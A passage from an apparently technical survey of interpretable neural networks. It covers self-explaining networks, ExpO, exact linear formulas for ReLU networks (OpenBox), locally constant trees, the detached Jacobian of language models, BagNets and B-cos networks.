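For LIME and SHAP, the explanation took the place of θ and the raw features took the place of h. The self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable. In one example, adding a little noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly.

The search for instability was more thorough for the self-explaining networks, which makes their advantage more convincing. But LIME and SHAP used only 100 samples per explanation, so some of their instability may have been sampling noise. Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since an explanation that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable.

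Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by setting one coefficient at a time to zero and checking whether the predicted probability fell most for the features with the highest scores. In their model, zeroing a coefficient removes exactly the contribution that the explanation lists, so the model's design largely guarantees good agreement. The test also holds the other coefficients fixed, although they would change if the feature itself did.

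*Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the code repository for a later attempt to reproduce the work, states that the model "rarely generates good explanations" and that enforcing stability reduced performance more than the original paper had reported.

### Whether learned concepts help

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider it natural to attach coefficients to raw features when the data is a table of meaningful measurements. For images they prefer to attach them to concepts, because pixel-by-pixel explanations are noisy and can change with a uniform shift in brightness. A doctor examining a scan for cancer, for example, looks for irregular or elongated tissue and would want coefficients on those properties.

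When no expert supplies the concepts, their network learns them with an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the image into a few numbers, the concepts, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. The training loss becomes

classification loss + λ × stability penalty + ξ × reconstruction loss

and the researchers encourage sparsity so that the concepts overlap less. To show what a concept means, they display the training images that activate it most. On MNIST, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another to stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, the network mistook a deer for a ship, and the explanation suggested that a blue background was responsible.

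The linear formula does not explain the second neural network, which computes the concepts. In the MNIST model, this network has the same convolutional layers as the one that computes the coefficients and differs only in its final layers. A reader must guess what each concept measures from a handful of pictures. If the guess is wrong, the reader will misinterpret the coefficients, even though they are exact.

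Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that an attacker can exploit this part of the network. They took an image of a 9 and a target image t, such as a 2, and looked for an altered image x* that minimised

‖h(x*) − h(t)‖ + λ × classification loss

The first term pulls the concepts towards those of the 2, while the second keeps the prediction at "9". No pixel value could change by more than 0.3. The altered image still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one, but its concepts were close to those of the 2. Across the test set, an altered image's concepts were typically closer to those of an image of another digit than an unaltered image's concepts were to those of the nearest example of its own digit.

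Zheng and colleagues were surprised that the coefficients θ(x) generally hardly changed. The stability penalty had protected them, but the concepts had no protection. The stability measure also misses this problem because it divides by the change in the concepts, so a concept layer that changes too much in response to small input changes makes the ratio look better.

They also attacked PrototypeDL, in which each concept is the image's distance to one of 15 learned prototypes. PrototypeDL's coefficients are the same for every input, so it is perfectly stable by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure. Before the attack, an image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the closest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2.

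Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept layer on such attacks, or limiting how fast the concepts can change with the input. The blog post *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks* takes up the second idea and adds that an autoencoder isn't guaranteed to separate an image into distinct properties. But even stable concepts may mean nothing to a person. The case for learned concepts is strongest when the raw features are useless as explanations, as with pixels, and someone has checked what the concepts respond to. With blood tests or loan applications, a learned concept layer replaces features people already understand with ones they have to interpret.

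*CoxSE* (2024) applies the self-explaining form to patients' raw features to predict survival. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps the learned concepts and the stability penalty for a network that allocates capacity to phone users. The term "self-explaining" is now also used for models without input-dependent coefficients. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), for example, applies it to networks that learn to identify a small set of features sufficient for the prediction.

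### Training any network to suit linear explanations

The stability penalty needs a network that already has the form θ(x)·h(x). Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, instead train a network of any design so that a linear model fits it well around each input. They call the method explanation-based optimisation, or ExpO. At each training example x, it

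1. draws random points around x,
2. runs the network on them,
3. fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares, and
4. adds the mean squared error of that fit to the training loss.

For f(x) = x² at x = 3, suppose the points are 2, 3 and 4. The outputs are 4, 9 and 16, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 6. It misses the outputs by 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, so the penalty, which is the mean of the squared misses, is 0.22. Because least squares has an explicit solution, gradient descent can adjust the network to lower this penalty.

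Plumb and colleagues prefer a neighbourhood to the gradient at a single point because small ripples in a function can dominate its gradient. The function x + 0.1·sin(50x) never differs from x by more than 0.1, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. A line fitted over a wide enough neighbourhood has a slope close to 1, which better describes the effect of a noticeable change in the feature. The penalty doesn't discourage steepness itself, since a linear model has zero penalty however large its coefficients are.

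The fit needs more sampled points than coefficients, because otherwise the linear model would match them exactly and the penalty would be zero. The computation required also grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, but it improved the explanations less on average.

The network keeps its own way of computing predictions, so people still need a post-hoc method such as LIME to get an explanation. The table shows mean squared errors on test data for four of the regression tasks. In these units, always predicting the average would give a prediction error of about 1. LIME's error is the difference between its linear model and the network's outputs near each input:

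| Task | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, ExpO | LIME's error, ordinary | LIME's error, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Release year of songs | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

For house prices, LIME's approximation differed from the ordinary network's predictions as much as those predictions differed from the true prices. ExpO cut LIME's error by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy. For predicting deaths in hospital, it cut that error from about 0.18 to 0.05, with an accuracy of 83.4 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for the ordinary network. L1 and L2 penalties barely changed how well linear models fitted. Plumb and colleagues also found that small decision trees are hard to explain with LIME, because a tree's output jumps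 at each threshold. Training a network to resemble a small tree therefore doesn't make the network easy to describe with local linear formulas.

Plumb and colleagues tested the explanations on people recruited online, who had to raise a predicted house price to a target range by changing one feature at a time. The participants saw LIME's estimate of how much each change would add to the price, but the names of the features were hidden so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about houses. The researchers excluded people who seemed to be clicking at random, which left 54 participants. These participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. Most of those who preferred the ordinary network said it let them reach the target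 quickly or easily. The researchers suspect that these participants benefited from its unreliable explanations, because the price could jump unexpectedly into the target range.

Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with a self-explaining network on a breast-cancer dataset. The self-explaining network was considerably less accurate than an ExpO network tuned for accuracy, but easier to approximate with a linear model. The ExpO explanations had an error of 0.039, which Plumb and colleagues define as a mean squared error. This corresponds to a typical error of about 20 percentage points of probability, although they describe it as about 4 percent.

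When they strengthened the ExpO penalty until the two networks were about equally accurate, post-hoc linear models fitted the ExpO network better. This comparison ignored the self-explaining network's own coefficients. With those coefficients, the error near each input was 0.000031, compared with 0.0035 for LIME on the ExpO network. But they varied more between neighbouring inputs than LIME's did, scoring 0.0021 compared with 0.000024 on a measure where lower is more stable.

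## Exact linear formulas and trees inside ordinary networks, from 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed their network around a linear formula, but an ordinary ReLU network already has a linear formula for each input, because each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. For inputs that activate the same units, the network is a stack of weighted sums, which combine into a single weighted sum of the raw features.

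### One formula per region

Take a network with two raw features and two units:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the point (2, 1), the sums inside the units are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, with coefficients (0, 2) and output 2. At (1, 2), the second sum is −1, so the second unit outputs zero and f = x₁ + x₂, with coefficients (1, 1) and output 3.

The list of which units are active is the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Checking the units one at a time gives a tree:

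- Is x₁ + x₂ positive?
  - Yes: is x₁ − x₂ positive? If so, f = 2x₂; otherwise f = x₁ + x₂.
  - No: is x₁ − x₂ positive? If so, f = x₂ − x₁; otherwise f = 0.

This is an oblique tree with a linear formula at each leaf. Each additional unit adds a test to every path, which doubles the number of possible leaves. Ten units give 1,024 possible leaves, and 22 give about 4.2 million. But some of these leaves are unreachable by any input. With two features, for example, each unit in a single layer divides the plane with a straight line. Three lines create at most seven regions, and ten create at most 56.

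In a deeper network, the sum inside a later unit depends on which earlier units are active. Once a path through the tree has determined which ones are, the sum is again a weighted sum of raw features. The later unit's test is therefore still oblique, but its weights differ from path to path.

The coefficients can change abruptly at the edge of a region. The points (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are close together and have outputs of 2.00 and 2.01, but their coefficients are (0, 2) and (1, 1). A reader would conclude from the first formula that x₁ has no effect, and from the second that it matters as much as x₂.

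### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, developed a method called OpenBox that computes these formulas directly. In a network with one hidden layer, the logits are

W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and b₁ and b₂ their biases. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The matrix W₂DW₁ holds the coefficients. At (1, 2) in the example, D removes the second unit and leaves (1, 1). Deeper networks add more matrices of the same kind. OpenBox runs the network once to find D and then multiplies the matrices, so it needs no sampling or fitting.

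Each unit's state is also a linear inequality in the raw features, so a region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. In the lender's two-unit network, the applicant with an income of 60 shares a formula with everyone who has more than one late payment and a debt ratio above half their income in thousands. Chu and colleagues include these inequalities in the explanation to show why that formula applies.

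OpenBox doesn't list every possible pattern. It goes through the training examples and stores each new pattern it meets. Chu and colleagues used an artificial dataset and two pairs of classes from a collection of small clothing images. They also trained a second version of each network with sparse weights that could not be negative:

| Task | Hidden units | Possible patterns | Patterns found | Patterns found, constrained weights |
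|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points with two features | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

On test images of coats and pullovers, the unconstrained network was 86.8 percent accurate and a logistic regression was 83.9 percent accurate. The unconstrained network's coefficients looked cluttered when displayed as an image. The constrained network was almost as accurate, at 86.7 percent, and its coefficients clearly highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers.

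More than 98 percent of the training images fell in a single region of that constrained network, and the region's formula classified 89.4 percent of them correctly. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network puts a few difficult images in other regions so that a linear classifier can separate the rest. But even if this formula were wrong about every image outside its region, it would be right for 88 percent of the whole training set, compared with 84.7 percent for the logistic regression. A single linear classifier could therefore have done better than the logistic regression did, so at least some of the network's lead in training accuracy did not depend on having several formulas.

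Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each pair. OpenBox's predictions always equalled the network's, which is inevitable because OpenBox only rearranges the network's arithmetic. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags, and greatly for coats and pullovers. Some of LIME's predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1 because LIME fits a straight line to the probability. OpenBox avoids this by computing logits and then converting them to probabilities.

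A more informative test compared each image's explanation with its nearest neighbour's. OpenBox gave identical coefficients for about half of the pairs, because both images were in the same region. LIME's explanations were less similar throughout.

In another test, the researchers set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and measured how much the constrained network's prediction changed. It changed more when the pixels were chosen by OpenBox's coefficients than by LIME's. Zeroing pixels can move an image into a different region, where its original coefficients no longer apply. This was probably rare here because so many images shared one region, so the test provides little evidence about networks with many regions.

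### How far a formula reaches

Ten hidden units can't divide the images very finely. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) examined a larger network trained on MNIST and found that each of the 10,000 test digits fell in a different region, so no two shared a formula.

They measured the distance from an input to the edge of its region. If z is the sum inside a unit and ∇z its gradient with respect to the raw features, the unit switches on or off at a distance of

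|z| / ‖∇z‖

and the smallest of these distances over all units is the input's margin. At (2, 1) in the two-unit example, the distances are 3/√2 = 2.12 and 1/√2 = 0.71, so the formula 2x₂ holds for any move shorter than 0.71.

To enlarge the regions, Lee and colleagues added a penalty for each unit,

‖∇z‖² + C × max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term favours small gradients and the second favours sums far from zero, both of which increase the distance. The penalty doesn't involve the labels. The margins below are totals over all pixels, so the formula is certain to hold for any change to the image that adds up to less:

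| Training | Accuracy (%) | Regions among 10,000 test digits | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 10,000 | 0.0053 |
| Penalty, C = 0.25 | 98 | 9,986 | 0.0530 |
| Penalty, C = 1 | 97 | 8,523 | 0.1593 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0053 in a single pixel is less than two steps on the usual 256-step grey scale. The penalty increased the margin tenfold with no loss of accuracy, and thirtyfold with a loss of one percentage point. But most digits still had a formula that no other digit shared. In the network with the largest regions, some regions contained both 1s and 7s.

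Computing the margins for an 18-layer network and photographs of 256 kinds of object would have taken too much hardware, so Lee and colleagues instead searched near each photograph for the largest change in the gradient. The penalty lowered the median of these largest changes by only about 6 percent, from 1,118 to 1,047.

Even when regions are small, a formula can remain a good approximation across many of them if the coefficients change only slightly from one region to the next. The margin measures how far a formula stays exact, while Plumb and colleagues' ExpO penalty measures how well a formula fits over a neighbourhood, whether or not it is exact anywhere.

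*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) trains networks to have larger linear regions to help guarantee that no small change to an input can alter its class. Inside a region the classifier is linear, so the distance to the boundary between classes is easy to calculate. After this training, the method could find the exact smallest change that alters the class for up to 99 percent of test points, depending on the dataset.

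Another approach is to have fewer regions. Sudjianto and Zhang used the Aletheia toolkit, which splits a ReLU network into its linear formulas. On artificial data with a circular boundary, an L1 penalty on the weights reduced a network to slightly more than ten nontrivial formulas. For their mortgage data, they chose a network with two layers of five units each, which has at most 1,024 activation patterns. On their own four-star scale, they give sparse ReLU networks four stars for explaining single cases and two and a half for explaining the whole model.

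Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, go further in removing weights. Their networks learn the probability that each weight is necessary and keep only the weights with a probability above 50 percent. Raw features can also feed directly into any layer, so if the true relationship is linear, training can remove everything except a linear formula. One such network reached 97 percent accuracy on MNIST with 935 weights, less than a sixth as many as a single path uses in Panda and colleagues' oblique tree for the same images.

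### Oblique trees from ReLU derivatives

The tree inside an ordinary ReLU network has a formula at each leaf, whereas a standard decision tree has a fixed answer. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) introduced locally constant networks, which also give a fixed answer at each leaf. They rely on the fact that a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each region. An output that depends on the input only through such gradients, or through the activation pattern itself, is therefore also constant within each region.

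Their practical version has one unit per layer, and each unit receives the raw features and the outputs of all earlier units. In one of their examples, the first test is whether x₁ − x₂ + 1 is at least zero. If it isn't, the second test is on −4x₁ + x₂ + 4. If it is, the second test is on −3x₂ + 8. One unit can carry out both versions of the second test, because its sum is

z₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 + 4 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

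When the first unit is active, its contribution cancels the x₁ term.

M units produce a tree with M levels, 2^M − 1 tests and 2^M leaves. Lee and Jaakkola tried at most 12 units, whose 12 lists of weights generate 4,095 tests. The tests can't vary independently, since any two on the same level differ only by multiples of tests higher up. Lee and Jaakkola prove that every locally constant network is equivalent to an oblique tree, and vice versa. But copying an arbitrary tree takes one unit per test, so a tree with 12 full levels could require 4,095 units. DTSemNet also gives each test its own units.

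An activation pattern has no useful gradient, so Lee and Jaakkola begin training with a smooth version of the ReLU and gradually replace it with the real one. Without this step, the network failed to learn properly from the HIV data below. They tested the method on predicting properties of molecules from 2,048 on-off features, each marking a chemical substructure. The figures are AUCs:

| Dataset | CART | TAO | Locally constant network | Random forest |
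|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bace | 0.652 | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.869 |
| HIV | 0.544 | 0.627 | 0.728 | 0.796 |
| SIDER | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Tox21 | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.781 | 0.839 |

The network was clearly better than the other single trees, though not as good as a random forest. On the HIV data, the other trees soon began to overfit as they grew deeper, while the network kept improving. Lee and Jaakkola attribute this to the shared weights. But a path with 12 tests can contain more than 24,000 weights, so a chemist could not check a prediction by hand.

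### What it means to say that networks are trees

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that converts a trained, fully connected ReLU network into an equivalent oblique tree, written as a program of nested if-then-else statements. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) similarly matches each run of a network to one path through a tree. Aytekin, who later designed LEURN, claimed in 2022 that neural networks are decision trees.

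For ReLU networks, the claim follows from the construction at the start of this section. Each unit becomes a test, each activation pattern a path, and each region's formula a leaf. Unlike TREPAN's trees, this tree gives the network's output for every possible input. An oblique tree with linear leaves can therefore compute any function that a ReLU network can.

Converting a network into a tree doesn't make the network simulatable in Lipton's sense. One path through a large tree can be quick to follow, but in a tree made from a network, every path tests every unit except those whose results earlier tests already determine.

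A network with 784 pixels as inputs, two layers of 50 units and one output takes 784 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 = 41,750 multiplications to run. Following a full path through the equivalent tree takes 100 tests and a leaf formula, each with 784 weights, or 79,184 multiplications. The tree needs more multiplications because its tests for the second layer use raw pixels as inputs. The full tree could have 2^100 leaves, about 10^30.

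Removing unreachable leaves greatly shrinks the trees of small networks, as OpenBox's 23 regions show, but each of those regions still has a formula with 784 coefficients. A person could follow the tree for the two-feature example above, and perhaps one for a small network on a few loan variables, but the equivalence holds for networks of any size, including those whose trees are too large to follow.

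### A language model at a single prompt

Many large language models use curved activation functions instead of ReLUs, so they have no linear regions. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless found an exact linear formula for the calculation a model performs on any one prompt.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with an embedding, a learned list of numbers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about three billion parameters, each list has 3,072 entries. From these the model computes an output list of the same length, which determines its prediction of the next token. Three kinds of step make the calculation nonlinear:

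- Attention mixes information from different tokens, using weights that depend on the tokens.
- Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of its spread.
- Gates multiply one quantity by another that also depends on the input.

Each step has the form A(x)·x. Golden computes A(x) for the prompt and then treats it as a constant. For example, the activation function Swish(x) = x·σ(x) gives 1.76 at x = 2, where σ(2) = 0.88. Freezing σ at 0.88 turns the function into 0.88x, which also gives 1.76 at x = 2. With every step frozen in this way, the model becomes linear, and its output is

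y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

where x_i is the embedding of token i and J⁺_i is a matrix for that token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, because the software detaches the frozen parts from its calculation of the gradient. The method requires layers without biases, which many open models have.

The relative error of this formula was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. Golden applied the method to models from several families, the largest of which was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025. It uses 64-bit numbers and models of up to 14 billion parameters, and reports errors below 10⁻¹³. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it comes from rounding, and the formula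 itself is exact.

The exact formula isn't unique. Suppose a gate computes x₁·x₂ and the input is (2, 3). Freezing x₁ gives the coefficients (0, 2), and freezing x₂ gives (3, 0). Both formulas produce the correct output of 6, but they attribute it to different features. The ordinary gradient is (3, 2), which gives 12 when multiplied by the input. This is why the ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce a language model's output.

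Golden freezes one factor in the SwiGLU gates of Llama models, but could have frozen the other instead. Golden also freezes the attention weights, so a word that mattered because it directed attention to another word gets no credit for that. These choices are reasonable, but the tiny error is not evidence for them, because other choices would have the same error.

### The low-rank findings

For a prompt of eight tokens, Llama 3.2 3B's formula has about 75 million coefficients, and they multiply entries of embeddings, which have no obvious individual meaning. Golden therefore summarises each matrix by its singular value decomposition. This breaks the matrix into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, and gives each pair a strength S. The stable rank,

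R = Σ S_i² / S_max²

indicates how many pairs carry most of the strength. With strengths of 10, 1 and 0.5, for instance, it is 1.01.

Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single pair of input and output directions accounted for nearly all of its strength. To interpret the directions, Golden looked for the tokens closest to them. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the strongest output directions were close to "most" and "first". The input directions were close to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some words with no clear connection to the prompt.

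The same analysis works for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers gave unintelligible words. By layer 25, words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" had appeared, and the predicted word, "only", became prominent in later layers.

Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The evidence supports this for a single prompt, but different prompts can use different directions, so a stable rank near 1 for each prompt doesn't limit how many directions the model uses across prompts. Stable rank also gives little weight to weak directions, which might still decide between two almost equally likely tokens.

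Golden also used the matrices to steer models. Golden computed them at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of another prompt, and blended the result into that layer's output. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden considers this evidence that the matrices capture real concepts, but describes the three examples as pilot results. If the middle-layer matrices are also close to rank one, each produces nearly the same output direction whatever it multiplies. The method would then work much like adding a fixed vector to the layer, which is a common way to steer models.

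### Exact at a point, but not nearby

Golden states that the formula is accurate only at the prompt it was computed for. The matrices are extremely different a short distance away, because the model's output curves strongly. The revised paper calls the model "pointwise" linear, and its title no longer includes "locally linear".

In the Swish example, the frozen formula 0.88x is exact at x = 2, but at x = 1 it gives 0.88 instead of 0.73. Its slope is wrong even at x = 2, since raising x to 2.1 adds 0.109 to the true output and only 0.088 to the formula's. Golden's coefficients generally aren't slopes either, even at the prompt itself. In a ReLU network, the formula for an input is exact throughout a region, however small, and its coefficients are the true slopes there.

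Golden argues that this matters less for language models, because real prompts consist of whole tokens and never include the points just beside them. That is true of the inputs, but people often want to know what the model would have predicted if one word had been different. Changing a word replaces a whole embedding and alters the attention weights. The formula accounts only for the output the model gave, so finding the new prediction requires running the model again. The designers of B-cos networks train them to make such coefficients meaningful for images, but no one trained the language model to do this.

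ReLU networks without biases avoid this problem because their ordinary Jacobian already reproduces the output and is constant within each region. Arcadia Science, a biotechnology company, uses exact mappings to interpret models of gene expression and of how genes relate to physical traits.

In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Golden contrasts the detached Jacobian with Anthropic's Jacobian lens. The lens averages ordinary Jacobians over many texts to estimate which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce later. According to the review, the lens will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. Those errors come partly from using the same average for every prompt, which also lets researchers apply the lens to new prompts without recomputing it.

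## Networks that sum local evidence or align weights with inputs, from 2019

A linear formula with one coefficient per pixel can reproduce a network's output exactly, yet its coefficients can still look like noise when displayed as an image. To address this, a 2019 approach added up scores for small image patches instead of single pixels. A 2021 approach kept one coefficient per pixel but built networks whose training pushes the coefficients to resemble the patterns the network responds to.

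### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed an ordinary image network, ResNet-50, so that each output of its last layer depends on only a small square patch of the photograph. They did this by replacing most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. A linear classifier uses each patch's features to score every class, and the logit for a class is its average score over all the patches. If an image had four patches, with scores of 6, 2, 1 and −1 for "flamingo", the flamingo logit would be 2, and the first patch would contribute 1.5 of it.

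BagNets are named after older "bag-of-features" classifiers, which counted small image features and ignored their positions. BagNets also ignore how patches are arranged, so, as Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

Limiting a BagNet to small patches lowers its accuracy less than one might expect. ImageNet test photographs are usually 224 pixels wide, and an answer here counts as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, a BagNet was 80.5 percent accurate, about the same as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 percent of the photograph, it was 87.6 percent accurate. Older bag-of-features classifiers had reached at most 75 percent, and VGG-16, an ordinary deep network, reached 90.1 percent.

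Since each patch has an exact share of the score, Brendel and Bethge could look up the patches that counted most for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text was the main evidence for "book jacket", so the network misclassified a miniskirt as a book jacket in a picture with prominent lettering. It misclassified a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of some pieces of cucumber.

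Ordinary networks also partly sum local evidence. Brendel and Bethge covered well-separated patches of an image one at a time and then all together. If a network sums the evidence from each patch, covering them all should change its output by the sum of the individual changes. This was nearly true for VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts of the image more.

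They also used BagNet heat maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its original answer to 0.26. When they chose the squares with explanations computed from ResNet-50 itself, the best of four methods lowered it only to 0.38. So a heat map can do well on a masking test even though it comes from a different network. Doing well on such a test shows that the heat map finds important regions, but doesn't show that it traces the network's calculation.

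A BagNet calculates its output by summing scores from patches of the image, so the sum shows exactly how much each patch contributed. But a deep network computes each patch's score from more than 3,000 pixel values, and the sum does not explain how. For example, a reader can see that the patch with the fingers counted towards "tench", but not whether the fingers or the green background mattered. BagNets are also slow, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570 for a ResNet-50.

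### Dynamic alignment networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, went back to formulas over pixels. Each unit in their networks calculates its own coefficients from its input x:

w(x) = g(Mx + b), output = w(x)·x

M is a learned matrix and b a learned list of constants. The function g rescales the result so that w(x) has length at most 1. The output equals the length of w(x), times the length of x, times the cosine of the angle between them. It therefore can't exceed the length of x, and it reaches that limit only if w(x) points in the same direction as x. Training pushes up the output for the correct class, which turns the coefficients w(x) towards x.

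If M could be any matrix, a unit could copy every input into its coefficients, and the explanation of each image would be useless because it would only reproduce the image. Böhle and colleagues therefore limit the rank of M, which limits how many patterns it can store. When they trained a single unit of rank three on noisy versions of three handwritten digits, its matrix came to store the three digits without the noise.

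On CIFAR-10, a small network of this type was 93.8 percent accurate, compared with 93.6 percent for an ordinary ResNet-56 and 78.5 percent for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining network. These networks took much longer to train than ordinary ones, and the researchers had no results for the full ImageNet dataset. In a follow-up, *Optimising for Interpretability*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) handled larger datasets by combining alignment layers with a conventional network. The output is a sum of contributions from features inside the network, and a reader again has to work out what those features are.

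### The B-cos unit

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, found a simpler unit that needs only one fixed list of weights, w, like an ordinary neuron:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) ŵ·x

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The designer chooses the exponent B, usually 2.

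Take the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the weights ŵ = (1, 0). The product ŵ·x is 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. With B = 2, the output falls from 3 to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Weights that point straight at the input lose nothing:

| Weights | Cosine | Output, B = 1 | Output, B = 2 | Output, B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A B-cos unit's weights always have length 1, so it can't double its output by doubling its weights, as an ordinary neuron can. For this input its output is at most 5, and it can rise only if the weights turn towards the input. A stack of such units likewise reaches its highest possible output only if every unit's weights are aligned with its input. Böhle and colleagues train with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the output for the correct class has to be large. One list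 of weights is used for many images, so it can't match each of them exactly and tends towards what the images of a class have in common.

The weights of a linear classifier, by contrast, depend on what the classifier has to tell apart. Böhle and colleagues show this with a cluster of points that has to be separated from another class in two different positions. With B = 1, the best weights for the cluster were very different in the two cases. With a large B, they pointed at the cluster both times.

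The argument from bounded outputs applies most directly to the 2022 networks, which had no normalisation layers. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) put these layers back because they make training easier. But Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that batch normalisation divides a unit's outputs by their spread, which cancels any overall scaling. Fixing the length of the weights then makes no difference, and the normalisation layer can scale outputs past the old limit. The cosine factor still weakens a unit's response to poorly matching inputs relative to well-matching ones, so some pressure towards alignment remains.

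### From one unit to a whole image

To get a linear formula, one attaches the cosine factor to the weights. The unit with weights (1, 0) then has the coefficients (0.6, 0) at the input (3, 4). Suppose the same layer has another unit with weights (0, 1). Its cosine is 0.8, its coefficients are (0, 0.8) and its output is 3.2. A unit in the next layer, with weights (0.6, 0.8), receives the outputs 1.8 and 3.2. Its cosine is 0.991, which gives the coefficients 0.595 and 0.793. Substituting the first layer into the second gives

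output = 0.595 × 0.6 × 3 + 0.793 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.07 + 2.54 = 3.61

so the coefficients on the original input are 0.357 and 0.635. With more layers, one multiplies more matrices:

f(x) = W_L(a_L) … W_2(a_2) W_1(x) x = W(x) x

where a_l is the input to layer l. Each row of W(x) holds one class's coefficients for that image.

This formula has no constant because the designers removed the biases. A bias adds an amount that belongs to no pixel and can be decisive. When Böhle and colleagues left the biases in some small B-cos networks with batch normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two most likely classes. Without biases, the pixels' contributions add up to the whole logit. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention, are an exception because they add a learned code for each patch's position, which works like a bias. Böhle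 and colleagues kept this code and report that the explanations were no worse.

Without biases, some networks learned to use the border of the image as a substitute, since every image has one. The border contributed a large positive amount to every class, and features of the object then contributed negative amounts to the wrong classes. The explanations were exact and complete, but they highlighted the border. Böhle and colleagues solved this by changing the training targets so that the best output for a wrong class is zero instead of a large negative number.

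The networks also receive six numbers for each pixel: its red, green and blue values, and one minus each of these. With only the three colour values, a black pixel would be all zeros and contribute nothing. The pairs also let the researchers turn the coefficients back into colours. In the published examples, the resulting pictures look like the object on an empty background.

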